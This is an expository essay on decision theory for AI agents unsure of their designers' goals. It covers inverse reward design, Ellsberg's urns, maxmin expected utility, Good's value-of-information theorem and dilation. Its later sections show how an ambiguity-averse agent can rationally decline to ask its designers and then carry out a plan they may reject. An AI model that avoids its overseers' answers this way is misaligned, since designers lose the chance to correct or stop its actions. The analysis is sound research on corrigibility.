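# The value of information, and of asking designers what they want, under ambiguity aversion

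## Uncertainty about what designers want, and aversion to unknown probabilities

An artificial agent that acts for people needs some account of what they want. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, that account is a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The agent tries to maximise its score, but designers write the rule imperfectly, and an agent that allows for this may be unsure what they want it to achieve. It can act on its best guess, do nothing, or ask the designers before acting (a query). A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good shows that asking is safe for an agent that maximises expected utility, provided asking takes no time or resources. The theorem does not cover agents that distrust any single set of probabilities and guard against the worst of several, and these agents sometimes prefer not to hear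 the answer. The reasons come from two bodies of work that developed separately, one on how to interpret a written reward function and the other on choice when nobody knows the probabilities.

### The written reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. Her reward favours speed and penalises grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice's terrain classifier has never seen. The classifier returns a meaningless label, the label produces an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in. The robot has correctly optimised the reward Alice wrote, but that reward matches the one she had in mind only on grass and dirt, because she never thought of lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives a more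 everyday example, in which a designer who works out a self-driving car's reward in clear weather may forget to specify that the car should slow down on a wet road.

The remedy in inverse reward design is to treat the written reward as an observation about the goal, in the way that a detective treats a note. The agent assumes that designers tend to write rewards which, in the environment they were thinking of, lead to behaviour they really like:

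P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

Here T is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the agent thinks the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one. It starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before the agent sees the written reward, and updates it to a posterior afterwards. The prior and posterior are both probability distributions over what the designer might have meant. For Alice's robot, lava has no effect on the reward under one candidate and carries a heavy penalty under another. Both candidates lead to the same behaviour on a lawn, so her written reward is equally good evidence for either.

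Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only fifty noisy numerical readings for each square. Robots that inferred a distribution over rewards and planned cautiously touched lava in far fewer runs than robots that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. These are small worlds with simple rewards, so the result is best read as showing that the inference can work.

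The cautious planning matters as much as the inference. An agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior behaves as if it were certain of the average candidate reward, so its uncertainty doesn't affect its decision, at least if it will learn nothing more before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case score across the sample. They acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected follow-up queries to the designer to solve this problem.

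Similar assumptions define the assistance game, a model in which a robot serves a human whose preferences it does not know. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list its principles: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain of them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. (The off-switch game, in which a robot may let a human veto its plan, belongs to this family.)

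All of this needs a prior. The only assumption *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes about the possible true rewards is that the agent has a prior over them and can compute an approximate posterior. No path in Alice's training environment crosses lava, so T takes the same value whatever penalty the true reward assigns to lava, and the written reward carries no information about that penalty. If the prior treats the penalty for lava as independent of everything else, the posterior for that penalty is the same as the prior, so the evidence can't correct a mistake about lava that would destroy the robot.

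### Risk and ambiguity

In decision theory, risk means that the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair die, and ambiguity means that they are unknown. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that reasonable people deliberately treat the two differently. His simplest example has two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while Urn B holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Each bet is on one urn and one colour, and pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour.

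Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But they would rather bet on red from urn A than on red from urn B, and would also rather bet on black from A than on black from B. No single probability of drawing red from B can explain both preferences. If someone prefers red from A because she thinks red from B is less likely than one half, she must think black from B is more likely than one half, and should choose urn B when the prize is on black. Her choices imply that the probabilities of the two colours in urn B add up to less than one.

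In a second version, one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red, which has a known chance of one third, to a bet on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. If the experimenter adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets, people tend to switch to preferring black-or-yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds, to red-or-yellow, whose chance could be as low as one third. An expected-utility maximiser would not switch, because the change is the same for both bets.

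Ambiguity aversion is the preference for options whose probabilities are known. It differs from risk aversion, since the prizes in each comparison are identical. So8res, a sceptic writing on the forum LessWrong, points out that some behaviour only looks like ambiguity aversion. Someone who suspects that whoever offers the bet has rigged urn B has an ordinary reason to avoid it, and an expected-utility maximiser with the same suspicion would also choose urn A. The preference is also not universal, since a minority of Ellsberg's respondents deliberately chose the unknown urn. Ellsberg thought the cautious majority act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst.

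The word "ambiguous" has another meaning in research on language models, where an "ambiguous request" is one that a reader can take in several ways. A request can be ambiguous in this sense even when the probability of each reading is known. A customer who asks for a hotel in Cambridge may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts, but if a travel company's records show that 70% of such customers mean the English one, its booking agent faces risk with known probabilities. Conversely, Alice's reward is numerically exact, but nobody can say how probable it is that a person who wrote it would mind the lava.

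### Sets of priors and maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the choices in Ellsberg's example by supposing that people know too little about urn B to form one prior. They hold a set of priors instead, containing every probability distribution they take seriously, and judge each bet by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it. If f is an option, u(f(s)) its utility in state s, and C the set of priors, then

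V(f) = min { Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) : P ∈ C }

and the agent picks the option with the highest V. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Gamma-maximin. Suppose a person thinks that urn B holds somewhere between 30 and 70 red balls, and let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. Either colour from urn A is worth 0.5. Red from urn B is worth 0.3, because the worst prior has 30 red balls, and black is worth 0.3 too, because for that bet the worst prior has 70. The minimum falls on a different prior for each bet, and this is what no single probability could imitate.

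In both the working paper and the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses as if by this rule exactly when her preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most are standard: she can rank any two options, her rankings are transitive and continuous, and she never prefers an option that is worse in every state. The other two conditions distinguish this rule from others.

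Certainty-independence weakens a central axiom of expected utility theory. In the classical version, someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state, because an uncertain third option might act as a hedge, cancelling the uncertainty in g but not in f. Under their other condition, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. It can be better, as with urn B. Bets on red and on black are each worth 0.3, but if a fair coin decides between them, the mixture is worth 0.5 because the chance of winning is exactly one half however many red balls the urn holds.

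So8res reports a sharper case from a conversation with a defender of the rule. A coin's probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet gains 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another does the reverse. The defender refuses each bet on its own, since its worst expected value is a loss of 6 cents, but takes both together for a certain 10 cents. So8res found this fishy, because people are often offered the first bet without the second, and someone who refuses each bet ends up poorer than someone who assumed even odds. The example shows where the two sides disagree. Each refusal is cautious, but whether refusing both is foolish depends on what else the person expects to be offered.

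The set C may describe the chooser's state of mind, which naturally extends the idea that people hold a single subjective prior. It may instead be the range of distributions that the facts leave open in a statistical problem, in which case, as Gilboa and Schmeidler note, the formula becomes Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. The difference matters to anyone building an agent, because a wide set can reflect either limited evidence or a cautious temperament, and one cannot tell which from the agent's choices alone.

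The main alternative to maxmin is the smooth ambiguity model. It assigns a weight to each prior in the set, applies a concave function to the expected utility under each prior so that low values count more, and takes the weighted average. The degree of caution can therefore be adjusted, whereas maxmin evaluates each option only under its worst prior.

### A plan that the designers may not want

A very small decision is enough to set these rules against each other. An agent has a plan ready. Carrying it out is worth +10 if the designers want it and −4 if they do not, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that they want the plan, its expected utility is

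10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

which is positive whenever p exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. An expected-utility maximiser with p = 0.4 values the plan at 1.6 and goes ahead. Now let the agent hold a set of priors in which p runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The plan's expected utility runs from −1.2 to 4.4, maxmin takes the lower figure, and the agent does nothing, although 0.4 is the midpoint of its range. Tossing a coin between the plan and inaction would not help. Inaction has the same value under both intents and so hedges nothing; half a chance of the plan is worth −0.6.

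Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe planning for the worst candidate reward along a whole path. This is the extreme case of the same rule, because it is equivalent to maxmin with a set of priors that includes every possible weighting of the sampled candidates, so p can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that plans this way rejects the plan if it scores badly under even one sampled candidate. A narrower set of priors allows the agent to act on good evidence short of proof, which is one reason to prefer priors to bare lists of possible goals.

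The maxmin agent's choice depends on scoring inaction as 0. Suppose the payoffs measured regret instead, so that carrying out the plan scores 0 if the designers want it and −4 if they do not, while doing nothing scores −10 if they want it and 0 if they do not. The difference between acting and not acting is the same as before in each case, so an agent with any single prior makes the same choice. But the maxmin agent now carries out the plan, because when the probability that the designers want it ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the plan's worst expected value is −3.2 and inaction's is −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the same problem in Lavaland, where the cautious robots' behaviour depended on which outcome counted as zero, and they compared several reference points before choosing one. Scoring inaction as 0 whatever the designers want suits cases where doing nothing leaves them where they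 already were, but it is a poor fit for emergencies.

### Why a designer might want an ambiguity-averse agent

The case for building such an agent begins with situations in which nobody has enough information for precise probabilities. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) suggests that designers may want agents that can handle these situations, and the lava example shows how such situations arise even after careful inference. A designer could still choose a precise probability. So8res takes roughly this view, arguing that a person eventually has to act and should then use the most accurate probability available, however uncomfortable it feels.

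Severe losses make this advice harder to follow. An expected-utility maximiser already grows more careful as the stakes rise, so severe losses alone do not justify maxmin. If an unwanted plan meant a loss of 90 instead of 4, the agent would act only if p exceeded 0.9. But suppose that one defensible prior puts p at 0.85 and another at 0.95. The plan is then worth −5 on the first and +5 on the second, so whether the agent risks losing 90 depends on which prior it uses, and no evidence can settle that choice. A maxmin agent holds back in such cases, but goes ahead, as an expected-utility maximiser would, when every prior in the set favours the plan.

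Neth adds that many people are averse to ambiguity and might want an agent acting for them to share that attitude. This argument is weaker if So8res is right that human ambiguity aversion is a bias, though So8res grants that a rational agent could have such preferences. A referee of Neth's paper objected that if ambiguity-averse agents are dangerous, designers should not build them and people should live with assistants that ignore ambiguity. Neth calls the objection reasonable but considers going without ambiguity-averse agents a significant loss.

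The danger the referee saw concerns queries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked to questions for the designer as a way to keep cautious agents from useless inaction. Neth observes that an ambiguity-averse agent is no longer guaranteed to want to learn the answers.

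## Why an expected-utility maximiser never loses by free information

I. J. Good's theorem, published in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), concerns an agent that can either choose an option now or first hear the answer to a question and then choose among the same options. If the agent maximises expected utility and the answer is free, it expects to do at least as well by asking first. It expects to do strictly better unless one option would be best whatever the answer.

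The proof takes a few lines. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of option a on the agent's present probabilities, EU(a | e) its expected utility after answer e, and P(e) the probability of that answer. The claim is that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

Let a* be the option that is best now. The agent can still choose a* after any answer e, so its best option then is worth at least EU(a* | e). The left side averages these best values over the answers, so it is at least Σₑ P(e) · EU(a* | e), which equals EU(a*), the right side. As Bradley and Steele (2016) write in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, an average of maximums is never lower than the maximum average.

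Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that wants to maximise national income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because the best single regime is still available in every state. The possible answers correspond to the states, and asking lets the agent choose separately for each answer.

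### The plan with a single prior

The plan from the previous section is worth +10 if the designers want it and −4 if they do not, and inaction is worth 0. Suppose the agent has a single prior, which gives probability 1/2 to the designers wanting the plan. Acting at once is then worth 3. If the agent asks first and the answer is perfectly reliable, half the time it hears yes, acts and gains 10, and half the time it hears no and does nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 5, so the value of information is 2.

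Now suppose the answer is right with probability 0.9, whether or not the designers want the plan. After a yes, the probability that they want it rises to 0.9 and the plan is worth 8.6. After a no, the probability falls to 0.1, the plan is worth −2.6, and the agent does nothing. Each answer is equally likely, so asking first is worth 4.3. The same calculation for other reliabilities gives:

| Reliability of the answer | Plan's value after yes | Plan's value after no | Value of asking first | Gain over acting now |
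|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −2.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 7.2 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 5/7 (about 71%) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 3 | 0 |

If the source is right between 2/7 and 5/7 of the time, its answer doesn't change what the agent does. For example, a no from a source that is right 60% of the time leaves the probability at 0.4, still above the 2/7 at which the plan breaks even, so the agent goes ahead whatever the answer. A source that is wrong more often than this is useful again, because the agent can reverse its answers. A source that is right 10% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the agent knows how accurate it is.

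A confident agent also gains less. If it starts with a probability of 0.95 that the designers want the plan, a "no" from the 90% source lowers the probability only to about 0.68, and the agent carries on.

Asking can still turn out badly. With the 90% source, there is a 45% chance that a correct no stops an unwanted plan and saves 4, and a 5% chance that a mistaken no stops a plan the designers wanted and loses 10. The expected saving of 1.8 minus the expected loss of 0.5 gives the 1.3 in the table. In those 5% of cases, the agent would have done better not to ask, but it couldn't have known that beforehand.

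The idea is older than Good's note. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds it in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good cited Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Lindley (1965) as partial anticipations. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson to these precursors.

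Ramsey's version explains why weak answers have no value in the table. He plotted the best value an agent can expect against its probability p. For the plan, this graph is flat at 0 until p reaches 2/7 and then rises in a straight line. The 90% source moves p from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, on opposite sides of the bend, so the average height of the graph at those two points (4.3) exceeds its height at 0.5 (3). The 60% source moves p to 0.4 or 0.6, which lie on the same straight stretch, so the average height is still 3. Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust its action continuously, so his graph curved everywhere and any relevant information had some value. An agent that can only act or refrain cannot make such adjustments, so its graph has straight stretches where weak information adds nothing.

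### Comparing one answer with another

Good's theorem compares an answer with no answer, but an agent may also have to choose between two questions, or between two people to ask. The statistician David Blackwell studied this choice in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an experiment is any source of results whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. A query about the plan is an experiment with two states, since the designers either want the plan or do not.

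One experiment is a garbling of another if someone who sees the results of the second could imitate the first by adding random noise, without knowing the true state. For example, reversing one in eight of the 90% source's answers at random gives a source that is right 80% of the time. An agent with a single prior never expects to do better with the garbled version than with the original. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the agent could add the noise to the original answer and then act as it would have on the garbled one, with the same expected utility.

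The converse is harder to prove. If one experiment is not a garbling of another, the first is strictly better for some prior and some decision, and the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how to find them. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951, which is enough for the plan, but left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and proves the result without that restriction.

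Getting no answer is the most extreme garbling of an answer, since anyone who has an answer can discard it. Good's theorem therefore follows from the easy half of Blackwell's. Blackwell also ranks answers in a way that holds for every prior and every set of payoffs. If designers remove random noise from their replies, they can be sure that no expected-utility maximiser will expect to lose by the change, even if they don't know its prior or what is at stake.

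*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* describes the ranking as a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose the agent can consult one of two reviewers. A lenient reviewer approves every plan the designers want and half of those they do not. A strict reviewer rejects every plan they do not want and half of those they do. Neither reviewer's verdict is a garbling of the other's. For the agent with p = 1/2, consulting the lenient reviewer is worth 4. Consulting the strict one is worth 3, no better than acting at once, because a rejection only lowers p to 1/3, at which the agent still goes ahead.

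The order reverses if carrying out an unwanted plan loses 90 instead of 4, because the agent then needs p above 0.9 before it will act. Approval from the lenient reviewer raises p only to 2/3, so the agent does nothing whether or not that reviewer approves. Approval from the strict reviewer makes it certain that the designers want the plan, and consulting that reviewer is worth 2.5. Which mistakes matter more depends on the stakes, so neither reviewer is the better one to consult in every case.

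### What the proof takes for granted

Good's proof has six premises. The agent has one probability function, and it maximises expected utility. It is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means applying Bayes' rule to what it learns. The possible answers form a partition, so exactly one of them is true, and the agent will learn which. Asking is free, and it changes neither the options nor their values.

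The first two premises do not hold under ambiguity aversion. The other four can fail even for an agent with a single prior, so a designer who sees an agent refuse to ask would need to rule out those failures before blaming ambiguity aversion.

The same utilities can appear on both sides of Good's inequality because the information is assumed to be free. Delay, computation and the designers' attention all count as costs. For the plan, the agent should pay up to 2 for a perfect answer and up to 1.3 for one that is 90% reliable, so if a query costs 1.5, it should ask only if the answer will be perfect. Unwelcome knowledge can also be a cost, as in Bradley and Steele's example of a friend who offers to tell you how the novel you are reading ends.

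The proof also needs a* to remain available, with the same value, after the agent has asked. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later use, but lights it to check that it is dry. Similarly, Neth points out in the paper on off-switching that proposing a plan to someone might change her preferences. An agent that asks its designers whether they want a plan may therefore change whether they want it.

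Because the answers form a partition, their probabilities add up to one, and averaging the expected utility of a* over them gives back its original expected utility. Ahmed and Salow describe a case where this fails. An unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions, and a glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you give probability 2/3 to an even number, although the true number is odd. Likewise, if the true number is even, you give probability 2/3 to an odd number.

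Suppose you can bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking you would decline both, but after looking you would always buy the losing one. You can't correct for this, because you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open. Ahmed and Salow grant that philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way. The problem matters less for an agent that receives a typed yes or no, since it can usually tell which it has received.

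*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to agents that update on uncertain evidence using Richard Jeffrey's rule, under which an observation can make a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms weakens the requirement further, requiring only that the agent, before learning, regard the coming change in its probabilities as a legitimate way to learn. For example, if it supposes that it will end up giving some claim probability 0.8, then on that supposition it must already give the claim probability 0.8.

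### Doubts about one's own updating

Neth observes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, and that actually doing so is not enough. The proof calculates the value of each later choice from the agent's present conditional probabilities, so it assumes that the agent will still be using them when it chooses. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, because people make well-known errors of reasoning, a stroke could impair anyone's judgment, and how a person's beliefs will change is an empirical matter.

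In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. Correct updating on the first toss gives a probability of 2/3 that the second will land the same way. A moderate bet wins or loses 1 dollar, and a very risky bet wins 2 or loses 10. Without seeing the first toss, Ann's best expected gain is 0. If she sees it and updates correctly, she makes the moderate bet on the same side, with an expected gain of 1/3. But with probability ε she will overreact, raise the probability to 0.9 and make the very risky bet, on which she now expects to lose 2 dollars. Seeing the toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε exceeds 1/7. Ann should then refuse free and relevant information, although she maximises expected utility and may never overreact.

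Similarly, suppose the agent thinks that if it asks the 60% source, there is a probability ε that it will treat a no as decisive and abandon the plan. It should still go ahead after a no, because the plan is still worth 1.6. Half the answers are no, so asking has an expected value 0.8ε lower than acting at once. The same tendency does no harm with the 90% source, because the agent should abandon the plan after a no from that source.

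Neth proves that for every agent with some doubt about its updating, there is a possible decision in which it should refuse free information. Neth chooses payoffs so that the break-even probability lies between the probability the agent should reach and the one it fears it will reach. An error in updating then leads to the wrong choice. The result assumes that errors in updating are unrelated to which option is best. Under the same assumption, Neth shows that doubt can never increase the value of information.

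These results do not imply that a slightly doubtful agent should often refuse to ask. Ann still gains from seeing the first toss if ε is less than 1/7, and small errors matter only when they move the agent past a break-even point. But the premise seems doubtful for real machines. In the paper on off-switching, Neth notes that exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so an artificial agent will at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced one would probably know this. Such an agent could avoid its designers' answers without being averse to ambiguity.

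### The two premises that ambiguity aversion gives up

Under expected utility, the value of asking is an average of the values reached after each answer. Skyrms stresses that Good's theorem uses Savage's version of the theory, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as evidence about the state of the world.

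In Newcomb's problem, for example, a good predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expected an evidential decision theorist to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. If she offers him a look inside before he chooses, he will presumably refuse. After looking, he would take both the box and the thousand dollars whatever he saw, and doing so is evidence that the box is empty.

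Theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also conflict with Good's theorem. Neth reports that such agents sometimes avoid evidence because they are especially concerned that it may mislead them. These agents can have a single, precise prior, so aversion to information does not by itself show that an agent is unsure of the probabilities. Maxmin expected utility instead ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. The lowest average over those priors need not equal the average of the lowest values after each answer, so the last step of Good's proof fails.

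The remaining premise is that the agent has a single probability function, so it judges the query and makes its later choice by the same probabilities. This matters even when each person has a precise prior. Neth notes that, as Good recognised in 1974, the argument doesn't apply when one person decides whether someone else should learn something before choosing. Suppose the designers know that they want the plan, while the agent still gives this a probability of 1/2. The designers therefore value acting at once at 10 and asking through the 90% source at 9, because a mistaken no will stop the plan one time in ten. The agent expects to gain 1.3 by asking, but the designers would rather it didn't.

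For an agent with a single prior, the value of information is never negative, even when the agent is unsure how reliable the source is. If it thinks the source is equally likely to be right 60% of the time or always, it can treat a single answer as 80% reliable, and asking is worth 3.6. If it thinks the source is equally likely to be right 10% or 90% of the time, it learns nothing about the plan from a single answer, and asking is worth 0.

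An agent that holds a single prior and meets Good's other premises never expects to lose by asking. Bradley and Steele show that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that holds a set of priors and applies maxmin, because it may evaluate the query under one prior and its later choice under another. It can then disagree with its own later choice, much as the designers disagree with the agent about asking. This can happen when every possible answer would widen the range of probabilities for an event, an effect called dilation.

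## How free information gets a negative value under ambiguity aversion

Under dilation, an agent becomes less sure of an event whichever answer it gets. Wasserman and Seidenfeld call this a uniform loss of precision in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) and note that it conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result on free information. Their earlier paper, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), presents a general theory of dilation.

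Suppose an agent holds a set of priors and practises full Bayesian updating, which means that it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. Let low(E) and high(E) be the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives to an event E. A question dilates E if, for every possible answer e,

low(E | e) < low(E) ≤ high(E) < high(E | e)

This is the strict form. In the weaker form, the new range may share one end with the old range, as long as it is wider.

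A coin toss can produce dilation. *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2015) retells Seidenfeld's example of an event G whose probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin that is independent of G. The coin matches G if it lands heads and G is true, or tails and G is false. If g is the probability of G, the probability of a match is g/2 + (1 − g)/2, which is 1/2 whatever g is.

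Now suppose the agent sees how the fair coin landed. If it landed heads, a match requires G to be true; if tails, a match requires G to be false. In both cases, the probability of a match ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas before the agent saw the coin it was exactly one half.

Pedersen and Wheeler add a bet to the example. The agent must either take the bet, which wins a dollar on a match and loses a dollar otherwise, or pay 50 cents to get out of it. Before seeing the coin, the agent values the bet at exactly 0 and takes it. After seeing the coin, the worst prior gives a match a probability of 0.1, so a maxmin agent values the bet at −80 cents and pays the 50 cents. It does this whichever way the coin lands, so seeing the coin is worth −50 cents, and the agent would pay any smaller sum to avoid seeing it.

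No agent with a single prior from the set would choose this. An agent certain that g is 0.9 would gain from seeing the coin. It would take the bet after heads, expecting to win 80 cents, and pay 50 cents after tails, for an average of 15 cents. An agent certain that g is 1/2 would take the bet either way and lose nothing by looking. The loss appears only when the agent applies maxmin to the whole set after seeing the coin.

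### The unclear-answer case

The same thing can happen when an agent asks its designers about a plan. The payoffs are still +10 for a wanted plan, −4 for an unwanted one and 0 for doing nothing. In the unclear-answer case, the agent knows there is a probability of exactly 1/2 that the designers want the plan, so acting without asking is worth 3 under every prior.

The agent doesn't know how far to trust the answer. The answer is right with probability q, whether or not the designers want the plan. The agent considers every q from 0.5 to 0.9 plausible, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The designers may be experts who have studied the plan, or they may have only glanced at a summary.

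The agent is sophisticated, which means that it works backwards: it predicts how it will choose after each answer and uses those predictions to evaluate the query.

After a yes, the probability that the designers want the plan is q, and the plan is worth 14q − 4. This runs from 3 to 8.6, so the agent acts. After a no, the probability is 1 − q, and the plan is worth

14(1 − q) − 4 = 10 − 14q

which runs from 3 down to −2.6. Maxmin takes the lowest figure, so the agent does nothing.

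The agent can foresee both reactions. Half the answers are yes whatever q is, because the designers are equally likely to want the plan or not. Asking first is therefore worth

½(14q − 4) + ½ × 0 = 7q − 2

This is 4.3 if q is 0.9 but 1.5 if q is 0.5, and maxmin takes the lower figure. Acting at once is worth 3, so the free answer has a value of −1.5.

An agent with a single prior that spread its belief evenly over reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 would treat the same answer as 70% reliable. The plan would still be worth 0.2 after a "no", so the agent would go ahead either way, and the answer would have a value of 0 rather than a negative value.

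The maxmin agent loses nothing by acting on the answer only if 7q − 2 is at least 3 for every q it considers credible. Its lowest credible q must therefore be at least 5/7, or about 71%. An agent with a single prior needs only its one estimate of q to meet that threshold.

The agent also avoids the loss if the whole range lies between 2/7 and 5/7, because it then goes ahead after either answer and asking changes nothing. The table below compares several ranges.

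| Credible range of q | Plan's worst value after yes | Plan's worst value after no | Value of asking first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 7.2 | −2.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 5/7 to 0.9 | 6 | −2.6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4.4 | −2.6 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3 | −2.6 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |

Widening the range for the designers' reliability from 0.5–0.7 to 0.5–0.9 lowers the value of asking them from 0 to −1.5, although the only change is that they might be more reliable. With the wider range, a "no" is alarming enough to make the agent stop the plan, but it might still be worthless. Raising the top of the range further would change nothing. The size of the loss depends on the bottom, so designers who want the agent to ask should give it evidence that their reliability is always above that minimum.

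If q runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent does not know whether to trust the answer or reverse it. The plan's worst value is −2.6 after either answer, so the agent does nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 0, and the agent loses the full 3 that the plan was worth.

Pedersen and Wheeler prove that strict dilation always has this feature. Each possible answer is evidence against the event under priors near the bottom of the new range, and evidence for it under priors near the top. They also distinguish proper dilation, in which the set of priors correctly represents what the agent knows about how the events are related, from improper dilation, in which it does not. If the agent knows that its designers do not usually say no when they mean yes, it should not allow q to be 0.1, and the loss of 3 comes from a badly specified set of priors. A loss of 1.5 is harder to dismiss, because people who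 have not understood a question may well answer it no better than chance.

The agent can lose by asking even without strict dilation. When q runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that the designers want the plan runs from 0.5 to 0.9 after a yes and from 0.1 to 0.5 after a no. The original 0.5 is at the edge of both ranges, so this is dilation only in the weaker sense. When q runs from 0.6 to 0.9, neither new range contains 0.5, so there is no dilation in either sense, but the agent still loses 0.8 by asking. After a no, the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the plan breaks even at 2/7, so the agent stops a plan that some of its priors still favour.

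### How an answer breaks a hedge

An agent that acts without asking carries out the plan whether the designers would have said yes or no. These two cases contribute ½(14q − 4) and ½(10 − 14q) to the plan's expected utility. A higher q makes the plan better in the yes case and worse in the no case by the same amount, so the terms in q cancel and the sum is 3 for every q. Because the two cases hedge each other, not knowing the source's reliability does no harm as long as the agent acts in both.

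An answer leaves the agent with only one of the cases, so nothing offsets the plan's dependence on q. After a no, the plan is worth 10 − 14q, and the agent stops because it fears that the no is 90% reliable. Before asking, however, the agent fears that q is 0.5, in which case a no carries no information and stopping gives up a plan still worth 3. The agent makes its later choice as if q were 0.9 but judges that choice beforehand as if q were 0.5, although no source has both reliabilities. An agent with a single prior uses the same q for both, as Good's proof requires.

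An agent would make this mistake if it valued always carrying out the plan by averaging the plan's worst value after each answer. It would get ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2.6) = 0.2. The true value is 3, and the average is too low because it combines incompatible assumptions: the worst value after a yes assumes q = 0.5, and the worst value after a no assumes q = 0.9.

Bradley and Steele's example makes the hedge easier to see. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Any black marble missing from one urn must be in the other, so the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet's expected value is 1.

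If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the contents of the other urn no longer offset the uncertainty about that one. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent declines the bet and gets 0. The agent would therefore pay any sum below 1 not to learn which urn was selected. Bradley and Steele also attribute to dilation other examples of paying to avoid free evidence, including one from Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

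In each example, the agent would lose nothing by learning if it could ignore what it learned. A resolute agent carries out the policy it judged best beforehand, even if it would now choose otherwise. It could ask its designers and still go ahead if they said no. The sophisticated agent cannot count on itself to ignore the answer, so it avoids learning it.

### Caution that leads to acting without asking

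A designer might choose maxmin hoping that an agent in doubt will hold back. In the unclear-answer case, the agent would hold back if it asked and got a no. But it foresees this, so it doesn't ask, and instead carries out a plan that the designers are as likely as not to reject.

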